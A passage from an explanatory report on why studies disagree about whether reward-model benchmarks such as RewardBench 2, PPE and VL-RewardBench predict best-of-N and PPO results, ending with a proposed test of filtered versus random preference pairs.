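Some of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of models. Among the eight open reward models in the paper's main results table that came out before its own new series, the correlation between PPE's human-preference accuracy and RewardBench 2 is 0.80. Adding the table's two general-purpose judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lowers it to 0.17. Both judges match over 67% of the human votes, more than any of the eight, but score only about 65% on RewardBench 2, below most of the reward models.

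The format of RewardBench 2 may contribute to this. In one of the two ways Malik and colleagues tested judges, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, which earns only partial credit, while a reward model's scores are almost never exactly equal. So a low correlation between two benchmarks can reflect how they test judges, and doesn't necessarily mean that either one ranks reward models badly.

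### Why the studies disagree

VL-RewardBench scores correlated above 0.9 with best-of-N results in one study but showed no clear relationship with them in another. The studies' different ranges of models probably explain much of this. The first study, by Li, Wei and colleagues, compared general-purpose judges, and scores on the benchmark run from about 28% for small open models to over 65% for GPT-4o. In the second, from October 2026, the reward models used as selectors scored between about 61% and 68%. When models are this close, differences in the answers they rank can easily outweigh differences in their general ability. The same effect appears among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used in PPO, where leaving out three very weak ones lowered RewardBench 2's correlation with best-of-16 results from 0.91 to 0.65.

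The kinds of models also differed. A general-purpose judge that understands images better will tend to do better on both the benchmark and the questions. A scoring layer with a few thousand trainable parameters can use only what the frozen model beneath it already represents, and what it learns depends heavily on its training pairs. Results for such layers may not apply to reward models trained end to end. The study also used only one training run for each comparison of selectors.

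The match between test and use seems to matter at least as much as difficulty. The correlations above 0.9 were for MMMU-Pro questions, which also appear in the benchmark. PPE's votes predicted other votes from the same site. RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-16 results on skills it tests, but not PPO results with a reward model from a different lineage. In the October study, training on the language model's own mistakes improved caption selection but lowered accuracy on other models' mistakes.

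A benchmark is therefore most useful for ruling out bad reward models. To choose among the good ones, a developer can have the intended language model write several answers to a few hundred typical prompts, check the answers, and see which reward model picks the best ones. The October study recommends this kind of test, which costs far less than a full training run. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also need to do at least a short training run afterwards, because the reward model that was best at selecting answers among Malik and colleagues' 17 was one of the worst for PPO.

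### Does filtering itself improve prediction?

None of these studies tests whether a filtered subset predicts performance in use better than a random sample from the same pool. Li, Wei and colleagues came closest. They had filtered pairs, random pairs and best-of-8 results, but they used the random pairs only to show that the filtered ones were harder, and didn't report how well accuracy on the random pairs predicted the best-of-8 results. BenchBuilder's comparison of selected and random prompts did measure prediction, and the selected prompts predicted much better. But it ranked chat models rather than reward models, and it selected prompts by their features rather than by whether models failed on them.

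Harder benchmarks could predict performance in use better or worse than random pairs do. Strong models' scores differ more on filtered pairs, so a sample of the same size ranks the models with less noise. But random pairs are more like the ordinary answers that a reward model compares in use, and they contain fewer wrong labels.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash would make a good test case because their scores are far apart on VL-RewardBench but almost tied on random pairs. If Pro also picked clearly better answers from a new set, the benchmark's filtered pairs would have captured a difference that matters in use. If both picked equally good answers, Pro's lead would reflect only the unusual pairs that the filter kept. A full study would repeat this test with a few dozen models, leave out the models used for filtering and other models from the same families, and use answers from a language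 model that contributed nothing to the original pool.
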